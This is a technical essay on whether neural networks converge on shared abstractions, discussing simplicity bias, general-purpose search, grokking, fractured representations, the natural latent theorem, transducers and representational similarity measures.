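Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, argue that as a model is trained on more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, but one that is good enough for five may fail at the others. Predicting the next word of internet text involves a huge number of tasks, from arithmetic to translation, so few representations should be good enough for it.

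A smaller set can still contain very different representations. In the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues studied, the second layer can undo any invertible change to the middle layer's activity, including for the outputs that an extra task adds. More tasks therefore determine what information the middle layer must keep, but not how it arranges that information. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from a theorem that task variety is the key factor, and that networks can converge if their tasks together cover the whole space underlying the data. Huh and colleagues do not extend their argument to specialised systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share little, and each may do best with shortcuts that have no use elsewhere.

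Huh and colleagues also expect larger networks to converge more. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle for different approximations, while two large ones are more likely to have it within reach. But a larger network also has more ways to solve the same task badly. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tried to quantify this for "compositional" solutions, which combine small reusable parts with few inputs each. For a target that needs P parts, and a network with L layers of W neurons, they bound the share ρ of compositional solutions among all those with low training error:

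ρ ≤ W! / [(W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))]

With three parts and three layers, the limit is 0.26 percent for a width of 6 and 0.00044 percent for a width of 60. Compositional solutions become rarer as networks grow, although training need not pick solutions in proportion to how common they are. Do and colleagues also argue that nearly all solutions in the smallest sufficient network are compositional, so training must find one. Their own formula contradicts this, because for seven parts with two inputs each, the smallest network has three layers of 14 neurons and the limit is already below two in a billion.

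Huh and colleagues use simplicity to explain why large networks do not end up spread across all these solutions. They argue that networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and that this tendency grows with size. Some of it comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The rest seems to come from the training process itself.

But a solution that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights rather than the length of a description. For example, a network can double a positive number with one hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both √2, or with two hidden neurons whose four weights are all 1. The squared weights add up to 4 in both cases, so weight decay does nothing to merge the two neurons, even though a programmer would call the two-neuron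 version needless duplication.

### The argument for general-purpose search

In 2022 Wentworth applied the idea of simplicity to planning. A general-purpose search, in Wentworth's sense, is a procedure that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth expects training to produce one for these reasons:

1. The fewer weights a solution needs, the more weights can vary freely without spoiling it. It then fills a larger volume of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to land on it.
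2. If the training problems vary widely, a few general components need fewer weights than many specialised ones.
3. Search can call on itself. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can handle both, so it saves more weights than one with a fixed goal.

Efficient search also needs heuristics, but Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them, so they need not be a collection of special-case rules. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination to help decide which corridor to try first. On this view, the heuristics are specific to an environment but useful for many goals, and a general procedure uses them.

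In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objected that a short program can take very long to run. People write short programs to save their own time. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, instead looks for the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used to compare candidate plans can't be used to improve a direct response. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics, except in settings such as random mazes, where no shortcut exists.

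Wentworth replied that the objection applies to brute-force search, but that people rarely list whole plans and compare them. Instead, they look for the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and fill in the details later. Vendrov agreed that people plan this way but would not call it search, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. Sceptics in the discussion also held that training finds functions with small weights, not short descriptions, and asked what short description GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, could have. One participant answered that the two may be related, because solutions with fewer independent features also seem to tolerate larger changes to the weights.

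The budget objection is weaker for current systems than it was in 2022. A model that writes out its reasoning runs once per token, so its total number of steps is not fixed, though each pass still has a limit. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela Chess Zero also suggests that a little planning can fit into one pass. Neither point shows that training produces one search procedure that works for all kinds of problems.

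### A learner that stops at the first solution

Even if a general solution is simpler, training may not reach it. Charlie Steiner (2022), in *Take 5*, calls this the problem of laziness. Once a network has one way of solving a problem, a second way doesn't improve its score, so training does little to develop one, an effect researchers call gradient starvation. The abstractions a network uses then depend heavily on its starting weights.

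Learning a shortcut can slow the learning of more general features. With the standard cross-entropy loss, if a classifier gives the correct label probability p, the gradient on that label's score has magnitude 1 − p. Suppose p starts at 0.5 for images of cows, so the gradient is 0.5. If the network then learns to identify cows from green pasture alone with a probability of 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01, and the training signal for learning the shape of the cow's body is one fiftieth as strong as it would have been.

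Steiner distinguishes abstractions that would be useful to most learners from those that a task requires. If training fails to find a required abstraction, the loss will be high. Steiner guesses that "discrete object" may be required, but that "human values" is not. One reply placed natural abstractions between the two groups, defining them as those that learning systems reach by small local improvements. This definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend but narrower, because it applies only to learners that improve in this way.

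Varied training data discourage shortcuts to some extent. A network that recognises cows by the pasture around them will make errors when the training images include cows on beaches, and a network that is constantly given new problems cannot rely on memorised answers. But varied data discourage a shortcut only if they include cases where it fails.

### How a general solution replaces memorisation

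Grokking is the clearest case of a network replacing its first solution. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example with division modulo 97, in which 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network answered at least 99 percent of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99 percent after about 79,000 steps.

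Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the Clock algorithm for modular addition, found that the general circuit forms gradually while accuracy on new problems hardly changes. The memorised answers disappear in a later "cleanup" phase.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason why the general circuit wins. A circuit is efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small weights. A store of memorised answers has to grow with the number of examples, while a general method does not. Beyond some number of examples the general circuit is therefore cheaper, and weight decay strengthens it at the expense of the other. With a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, plain gradient descent changes each weight w as follows:

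w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · (slope of the training loss)

Early in training, the slope of the loss drives most of the change in the weights. Once the network has fitted its examples, that slope nearly vanishes and weight decay becomes the main source of change. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes one family of accounts of grokking as slow movement among solutions that already fit the training data. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the case of linear models exactly. In these models, some combinations of weights can change without affecting any training answer, and only weight decay changes them. Under weight decay alone, a weight halves in about 0.69/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With η = 0.001, that is about 6,900 steps for λ = 0.1 and 690 steps for λ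 = 1.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this dependence with modulus 97, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

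Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 made generalisation about six times faster, but stronger decay prevented most runs from learning the general solution. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) found the same pattern across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, with the time to generalise inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay.

Weight decay speeds up grokking, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that delayed generalisation can occur without it. In the division task, all eight of Sheppard and colleagues' runs without weight decay also generalised, after a median of 1,255,000 steps, compared with 98,000 with weight decay. Some runs in the table that never generalised may have ended too early.

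Grokking supports the simplicity argument, but under favourable conditions, where the network sees a small set of examples repeatedly and a simple general solution exists. In Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues saw no general method replace the heuristics. A general mechanism can also be replaced after it forms. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* discusses networks that first used induction heads to learn from their prompt. They later switched to knowledge stored in their weights when trained without weight decay, but kept using the induction heads when trained with it.

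### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies good internal representations. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis says that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to split one concept across unconnected parts of the network and to let unrelated concepts interfere with one another. A network that counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another would have a fractured concept of counting. If the kind of object also interfered with the count, the concept would also be entangled. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept occurs once and can change independently of the others.

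The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced a new generation by random changes. Each picture came from its own small network. For every pixel, the network took the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), and output a colour. Some of its neurons used bell-shaped or wave-shaped functions. A bell-shaped function of x has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron could make a whole picture symmetric. Networks started small and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

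Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel, and the two skulls look identical.

The only inputs are the pixels of one picture, so one can draw any neuron's activity over all possible inputs as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, these maps are symmetric from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct maps. In the trained network, the maps are an irregular patchwork with fine ripples and look little like a skull, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

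The researchers also changed single weights step by step, redrawing the picture each time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They chose examples that show both networks at their best, and also published the complete set.

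Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network has clean features along directions that no single neuron represents. They plotted the main directions of activity and moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one divides the activity into features. Only the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. The result also held for networks that used only ReLU neurons.

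The comparison does not show what caused the disorder. Visitors to Picbreeder chose pictures whose descendants looked interesting, so they indirectly selected networks that change well. The trained network only had to match one picture, and because it was trained on every pixel, its disorder never caused an error. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters most. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything like a face, and later pictures built on it. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same evolutionary method produced much more bloated networks when it had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, so the fixed goal may matter more than gradient descent.

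Architecture also affects the features a network learns. Do and colleagues kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its weights by gradient descent, which produced partly symmetric features. They also repeatedly removed neurons whose maps closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much more orderly maps. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights brought no such improvement. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

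### From small pictures to large models

A network that draws one skull has a single task, so these experiments barely test the argument that training on many tasks favours general machinery. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network that had to draw trillions of skulls would eventually learn a single representation of their symmetry, and leave the question open. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, its neurons lost their clear meanings, which is slight evidence against the argument. But three pictures are very few, and unrelated pictures have little in common that a network could reuse.

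For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on inconsistent behaviour on similar tasks. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. These are a few trials on old models, and the tasks within each pair differ in more than their subject. For instance, replacing words in a sentence conflicts with keeping it grammatical.

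Kumar and colleagues add that better behaviour would not prove that the fracture has gone, since the network trained to draw the skull produces a perfect image despite its fractured internals. They are right, so only internal evidence can settle the matter. They count the heuristics in Othello-GPT and in language models' arithmetic as such evidence. But a narrow rule is not necessarily a fractured concept. Feucht and colleagues traced 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Each responds to only some sums, but the same neurons are used for numbers, months and hours. The hypothesis implies that there would be a separate adder for each subject.

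Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on language models is mixed. Researchers have found that these models represent days of the week, colours and counting as orderly curves and circles. But prompt changes that preserved meaning lowered GPT-5's performance at following instructions by 18.3 percent. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data on a topic may explain the difference.

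### A learned pressure towards regularity

The Picbreeder comparison left open whether gradient descent could reach orderly representations at all. In November 2026 Sheppard and colleagues, who include two authors of the original hypothesis, tested a way to push it there. Their unified factored organizer (UFO) is a second network that compresses the main network's activity to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The main network then minimises

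task loss + μ · reconstruction error

where μ sets the strength of the pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network gains by making its activity more regular. It cannot gain by just making its activity weaker, because the method first rescales the activity to a standard size. The UFO itself learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular patterns and the pressure on them would fade.

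The researchers first trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. With a UFO, the activation maps followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much better than with gradient descent alone. This is a visual judgement, and success depended on the random seed and careful settings. Both networks shown also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Tidier maps are partly to be expected, since the UFO directly rewards regular activity.

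The division task is a more independent test because it measures how soon a network solves problems it has never seen. Sheppard and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems, with eight seeds per setting, and recorded when accuracy on the other half reached 99 percent. A UFO can compress the activity of one component over many problems or the activity of a whole layer on one problem. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 99 percent, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

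| What the UFO compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no UFO) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| Single attention connections | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's attention | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| Single neurons | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The fastest version needed about 12 times fewer steps than weight decay alone, and about 114 times fewer when neither network used weight decay. Some of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a narrow channel of any kind. When it compressed a layer's attention, an untrained UFO with random weights made the network about three times faster, compared with 7.5 times for the trained version. For single attention connections, however, the untrained UFO kept seven of eight runs from generalising in time.

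The factor of 12 also depends on the comparison, because Sheppard and colleagues fixed weight decay at 0.03 but tuned the UFO by trial and error. In the other experiments with the modulus 97, stronger weight decay alone brought a sixfold gain. The step count does not include training the second network. So far the method needs fixed-length inputs, and the researchers have not applied it to large language models.

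Even so, the experiment shows that gradient descent can reach regular solutions without breeding or human selection. In the division task, ordinary training reached a general solution in every run, but only after many times more steps. So for this task, the laziness described in the objection delayed the general solution but did not prevent it. If a large model's training stopped before such a change, the model would keep its special-case rules, even if more training could have produced a general solution.

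## How shared abstractions and local heuristics can both be true

Networks can share a concept even if they compute it with different special-case rules. For example, Othello-GPT tracks the board with hundreds of local rules, and another network might track the same board with quite different ones. This is one way the evidence for shared abstractions could be consistent with the evidence for narrow rules. The table lists five such ways, along with the view that the two are inconsistent and that researchers have overstated the convergence.

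| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks share variables but compute them by different rules | Editing the variable has the same effect in every network, although different neurons compute it | Networks that predict equally well on all inputs but lack the variable |
| The heuristics themselves recur | Separately trained networks have the same rules with the same gaps, and make the same mistakes | Rules that change with the seed while accuracy stays the same |
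| One abstract algorithm has many implementations | A plan found in one network predicts how another will fail | Equally accurate networks that fail in ways the common plan cannot explain |
| Heuristics come first and general machinery later | With more training or a larger model, failures on unfamiliar inputs disappear | Heuristics that still do the work late in training and in large models |
| Networks agree only on the training distribution | Networks that match on familiar inputs differ on rare or longer ones | Separate networks that keep agreeing far outside that range |
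| Convergence is overstated | Similarity shrinks after corrections for chance, shared data and the choice of measure | Similarity that survives all these corrections |

Different views may be correct for different tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* points out that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist even within one model.

### The natural latent theorem and a network of heuristics

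Wentworth and Lorell make the position about shared variables precise by proving that any state which mediates between two observables determines their natural latent. Suppose a network reads X₁ and predicts X₂ as well as possible from it. Then X₁ adds no information about X₂ once we know everything that one of the network's layers passes on to the later ones. That state is therefore a mediator, and it determines the natural latent if there is one. This holds whether the layer computed its state with a clean procedure, a table of answers or a thousand narrow rules.

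As an illustration, suppose that X₁ and X₂ both contain the same number S, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 11, and that each also contains independent noise. S is a natural latent, because either observable reveals it and nothing else connects the two. Three imaginary networks store different facts about it:

- The direct network stores S.
- The remainder network stores S mod 3 and S mod 4, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4.
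- The shortcut network stores S mod 3 and whether S is at least 6.

The remainder network does not store S as such, but its two facts are enough to recover it:

S = (4 · (S mod 3) + 9 · (S mod 4)) mod 12

If S is 7, for example, it leaves remainders of 1 and 3 after division by 3 and 4. Then 4 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 31, which leaves 7 after division by 12. This calculation uses the exact Chinese remainder theorem, which McCracken and colleagues adapted to explain how neural networks perform modular addition.

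The shortcut network can also recover S if its training examples contain only the numbers 0 to 2 and 6 to 8. It takes S mod 3 and adds 6 if S is at least 6. This fails over the full range, because 7 and 10 both leave a remainder of 1 and are both at least 6. Each of the network's six possible states then fits two equally likely numbers, so one bit of S is missing. Given the state, X₁ and X₂ still share exactly that bit, so the state no longer mediates between them and ε_med is 1. Since ε_red is 0, the theorem allows at most one bit of uncertainty about S, which is how much the shortcut network leaves.

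The table also gives the result of fitting a linear probe for S to the two stored facts, written as ordinary numbers.

| Network | Bits of S missing in the training range | Bits of S missing in the full range | Variation in S explained by a linear probe in the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 81% |

The probe does far better on the shortcut network than on the remainder network, although only the shortcut network has lost information. The theorem guarantees that some calculation recovers S, but it does not limit how complicated that calculation can be. Here that calculation includes taking a remainder after division by 12, which no weighted sum can do. Giving each remainder its own neuron would not help the probe. Sun and Toneva use linear predictions between two networks' activity to bound how far the networks' algorithms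 can differ, and they acknowledge a related problem with representations that lie on complicated curved surfaces.

The same problem affects the interpretation of real probes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the answer position, a linear probe could read the last digit of each of the two numbers being added, but could barely read the last digit of their sum. The paper infers that training can produce an orderly local arrangement of numbers without a rule that extends addition beyond the training range. The probe alone cannot establish this, because the last digits of the two numbers together determine the last digit of the sum. It shows only that the sum was not available in a simple form at that position. Testing whether the model has a general rule requires numbers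 larger than those in its training range.

Suppose 1 percent of the shortcut network's training examples come from the six numbers it cannot handle. Its state then leaves an average of only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S, so its predictions are only slightly worse overall. But if it always chooses the more common of the two candidates, it gets every rare example wrong. Local rules carry a natural latent exactly where they are sufficient for prediction, and can lose it completely elsewhere. The theorem guarantees agreement between two networks only on inputs that both predict well, so it supports both the claim that networks share variables and the claim that they agree only on familiar inputs.

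### Transducers and nearly equal predictions

The natural latent theorem requires identical predictions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) examines how much of the result still holds when the predictions are only close. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an input, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Researchers use transducers to model how a system might keep track of a changing world. A transducer's interface is the set of probabilities of all output sequences, given the inputs.

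One of Cifuentes's example machines outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as long as the input is "continue", and repeats its last pending output when the input is "stay". Two states are enough for this, but a machine with four states can do the same by keeping two copies of each. Merging the copies turns the larger machine into the smaller one and leaves every step unchanged. This kind of mapping is called a reduction. In an ε-reduction, the probabilities for a single step may be off by up to ε, where 1 is the largest possible error.

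If all machines with the same interface reduce to one smallest machine, then learners that predict alike have a common core, even if some contain many duplicated parts. Whether machines reduce this way depends on the kind of machine.

Unrestricted transducers can lack a common reduced form, even an approximate one. Cifuentes constructs a simple interface for which no machine that implements it can serve as the common reduced form, even if the reductions are allowed any error below 1. If machines with slightly different interfaces are included, no machine at all can serve as the common reduced form for all of them with an error below one half. Machines that make the same predictions therefore need not have a similar structure.

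Linear transducers are better behaved. Their state is a vector, and each pair of input and output multiplies it by a fixed matrix. The smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. Cifuentes proves that this uniqueness is robust if the smallest machine has finitely many dimensions. If two interfaces differ by at most a small enough ε, the smallest machine for one maps onto the smallest machine for the other with an error of at most

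2Γε

where Γ depends only on the second interface. Halving the difference in predictions thus halves the bound. An invertible linear change can stretch distances, so the guarantee concerns shared structure and not shared geometry.

In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs provide. Each interface again has a unique smallest machine, but a small difference in predictions can mean that the machines no longer match. Cifuentes gives a sequence of interfaces that get arbitrarily close to a target, yet every approximate reduction to the target's smallest machine has an error of at least one half. This happens because one history becomes ever less likely but is followed by very different behaviour. Like the rare numbers in the shortcut network's training, it has almost no effect on the overall difference in predictions.

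The match holds again if the two interfaces allow the same histories and make predictions within ε of each other after every possible history, however rare. ε must also be less than half the smallest difference between the predictions of any two states in the target machine. Otherwise, states that predict nearly the same future are too easy to confuse.

Cifuentes considers linear transducers the more natural model of neural networks because a network's activity already consists of vectors, but notes that earlier experiments found structures like predictive states in transformers. The theorem about linear transducers covers only the smallest machines. Larger machines can also be mapped onto the common core under certain conditions, but no single limit on the error applies to all of them. This gap matters for networks made of many redundant heuristics, since they are far from the smallest possible.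 The model also leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers. To test it, Cifuentes proposes training networks on data from a known linear transducer and looking for that transducer in their activity.

### Recurring rules and recurring plans

The evidence that heuristics themselves recur across networks comes mainly from arithmetic. Naganna and colleagues found neurons that a model uses for equations, code and word problems alike, and they saw the same qualitative pattern in Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. But they mainly made comparisons within each model, and all three models come from one developer. The types of heuristic are also broad, so two networks could both have neurons that respond to ranges of answers but divide the numbers differently, one at 150 and 180 and the other at 140 and 175. A direct test would compare these boundaries in networks trained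 from different seeds and check whether the networks make the same mistakes.

Modular addition is the best example of networks implementing one plan in many ways, though critics can object that the plan is loose. Sorting is a second example. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All of them reached perfect accuracy on random sequences of that length. When the researchers switched off second-layer attention, some networks still sorted perfectly, but the others' accuracy fell to zero.

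At each step, the network has to find the next larger number in the list. Networks that can do without the second attention layer use the first to pick out several slightly larger numbers, about 3.6 on average, and their MLPs seem to choose among them. In networks that need both layers, the first handles most cases where the next number is very close. It also seems to give the second layer a rough upper limit, so the second layer only has to search between the current number and that limit. For typical gaps between numbers, the second layer's attention picks out the right number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for the first layer's.

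Saying that both types share the plan "find the next larger number" only restates the task. It doesn't predict their most important difference, that only the two-stage networks can sort longer lists. By the standard in the first table, this failure counts against a single shared algorithm for sorting. The result does support a reduced form of weak universality, since many seeds led to only two main types of solution. The two-stage networks also differ among themselves in how much of the work with close numbers the first layer does.

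### Whether general machinery replaces heuristics

Grokking shows that a general solution can replace an earlier one, but Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B relied on heuristics for arithmetic at every checkpoint they tested. The results from the sorting networks are also evidence against a fixed sequence. Gatmiry and colleagues trained these networks for 60,000 steps, long after they had reached perfect accuracy, and both types remained. They could steer a network towards either type by changing the scale of the starting weights in each layer.

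*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) suggests that the data matter more than the length of training. It studies simplified transformers that decide whether two points in a graph are connected, and splits their weights into a part that carries out a general algorithm and a part that carries out a heuristic. The algorithmic part's share grew throughout training, while the heuristic part's share first grew and then shrank, as the claim about early heuristics predicts. However, some graphs contained paths too long for the network's algorithm to follow, and training on these graphs favored keeping the heuristic. A one-layer version trained only on graphs it could handle ended up with just the algorithm in its weights.

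*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that whether a transformer learns a shortcut or an induction head depends on how much the distance between a repeated token and its earlier occurrence varies in the training data. More variety can therefore lead to a more general mechanism, but the graph study shows that training on examples beyond a network's capacity can lead to a less general one. Heuristics come before general mechanisms in some training runs, but this order can't be reliably predicted for a network whose data and capacity are unknown.

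A solution that uses more of the network isn't always more general. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two attention layers to find the smallest number in a list, and those that relied on only one of the layers did better on longer lists than those that used both. When the task was to make up an amount of money from coins, the networks learned a wider range of solutions, and the solution a network learned was less closely linked to its performance on longer inputs.

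### Agreement beyond familiar inputs

The sorting experiment is the clearest support for the claim that networks agree only on the training distribution. They stop agreeing on longer lists because the numbers in those lists are closer together. For example, if 16 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 512, only about 3 percent of neighbours in the sorted list are consecutive, like 41 and 42. With 256 numbers, half are consecutive, and with 512, all are. The single-stage networks cannot sort even a short list of consecutive numbers. Such lists are so rare in training that this weakness hardly affects the loss, and random tests at the training length do not reveal it.

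Studies of whole representations give a more complicated picture. In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), networks that shared more training data had more similar representations. This held for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, though similarity was lower on unfamiliar ones. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which take chemical formulas written as text and others the positions of atoms in space. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energies better had representations more similar to the best model's. On molecules very different from the training data, the models' representations were less alike in which structures were close neighbours, but more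 alike in their overall arrangement.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the models fell back on a representation with little information about the unfamiliar molecules, so this rise in similarity did not reflect a deeper shared understanding. Networks can look alike because they fail to distinguish the same things. A test of shared abstractions outside the training distribution therefore has to measure what the representations contain as well as how similar they are.

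*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that agreement between models is not tied to one task. It fits a linear translation between text embedding models on general text, such as Wikipedia, and then uses that translation to classify other material. The translation kept most of the accuracy, and a few examples from the new task closed most of the remaining gap. The correspondence therefore extends beyond the texts used to find it. However, Wikipedia was probably in the training data of all the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about inputs that are unfamiliar to the networks themselves.

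### The case that convergence is overstated

Some apparent convergence comes directly from the data. *Convergent Evolution* found that the periodic pattern in language models' number vectors, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, also appears in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The pattern also survived when the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the same frequencies. A transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, both learned the pattern from the same text. But a linear probe for a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and no better than chance on the LSTM's vectors, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

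This is possible because the pattern depends on averages. The average vector for numbers ending in 3 may be far from the average for numbers ending in 4, even if the individual vectors are so spread out that the two groups overlap. Researchers who look only for the periods will report a universal feature, while those who test whether a simple readout can use it will report a difference between models.

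Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for chance and found little evidence that networks converge in their overall geometry. They think this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, and note that a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't prove there is none. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The same pair of networks can therefore pass a weak criterion, such as shared neighbours, and fail a strong one, such as shared distances.

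Shi and colleagues also think part of the correction went too far. The chance level of the best score over all pairs of layers differs between models. For the LLaMA models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

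Other evidence for convergence became weaker under the same scrutiny. The spanning trees that You and colleagues compared mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two such trees share join an input to its nearest neighbour. They also examined a report that the overlap between neighbours collapses on larger test sets. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01 percent of 100,000, which is a much finer test. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set, the overlap stays nearly stable.

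Meeting even the strictest of these criteria would not prove that two networks use the same rules, and a low score does not prove that they lack a common variable, as the remainder network illustrates. If two networks make the best possible predictions of the same observables, both contain every natural latent of those observables, whatever their rules. A critic could still show that one network contains a latent only in a form that no simple probe can read and no simple edit can change. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then be true of the information in the networks, but it would be of little help to someone looking for a human concept inside an AI system.
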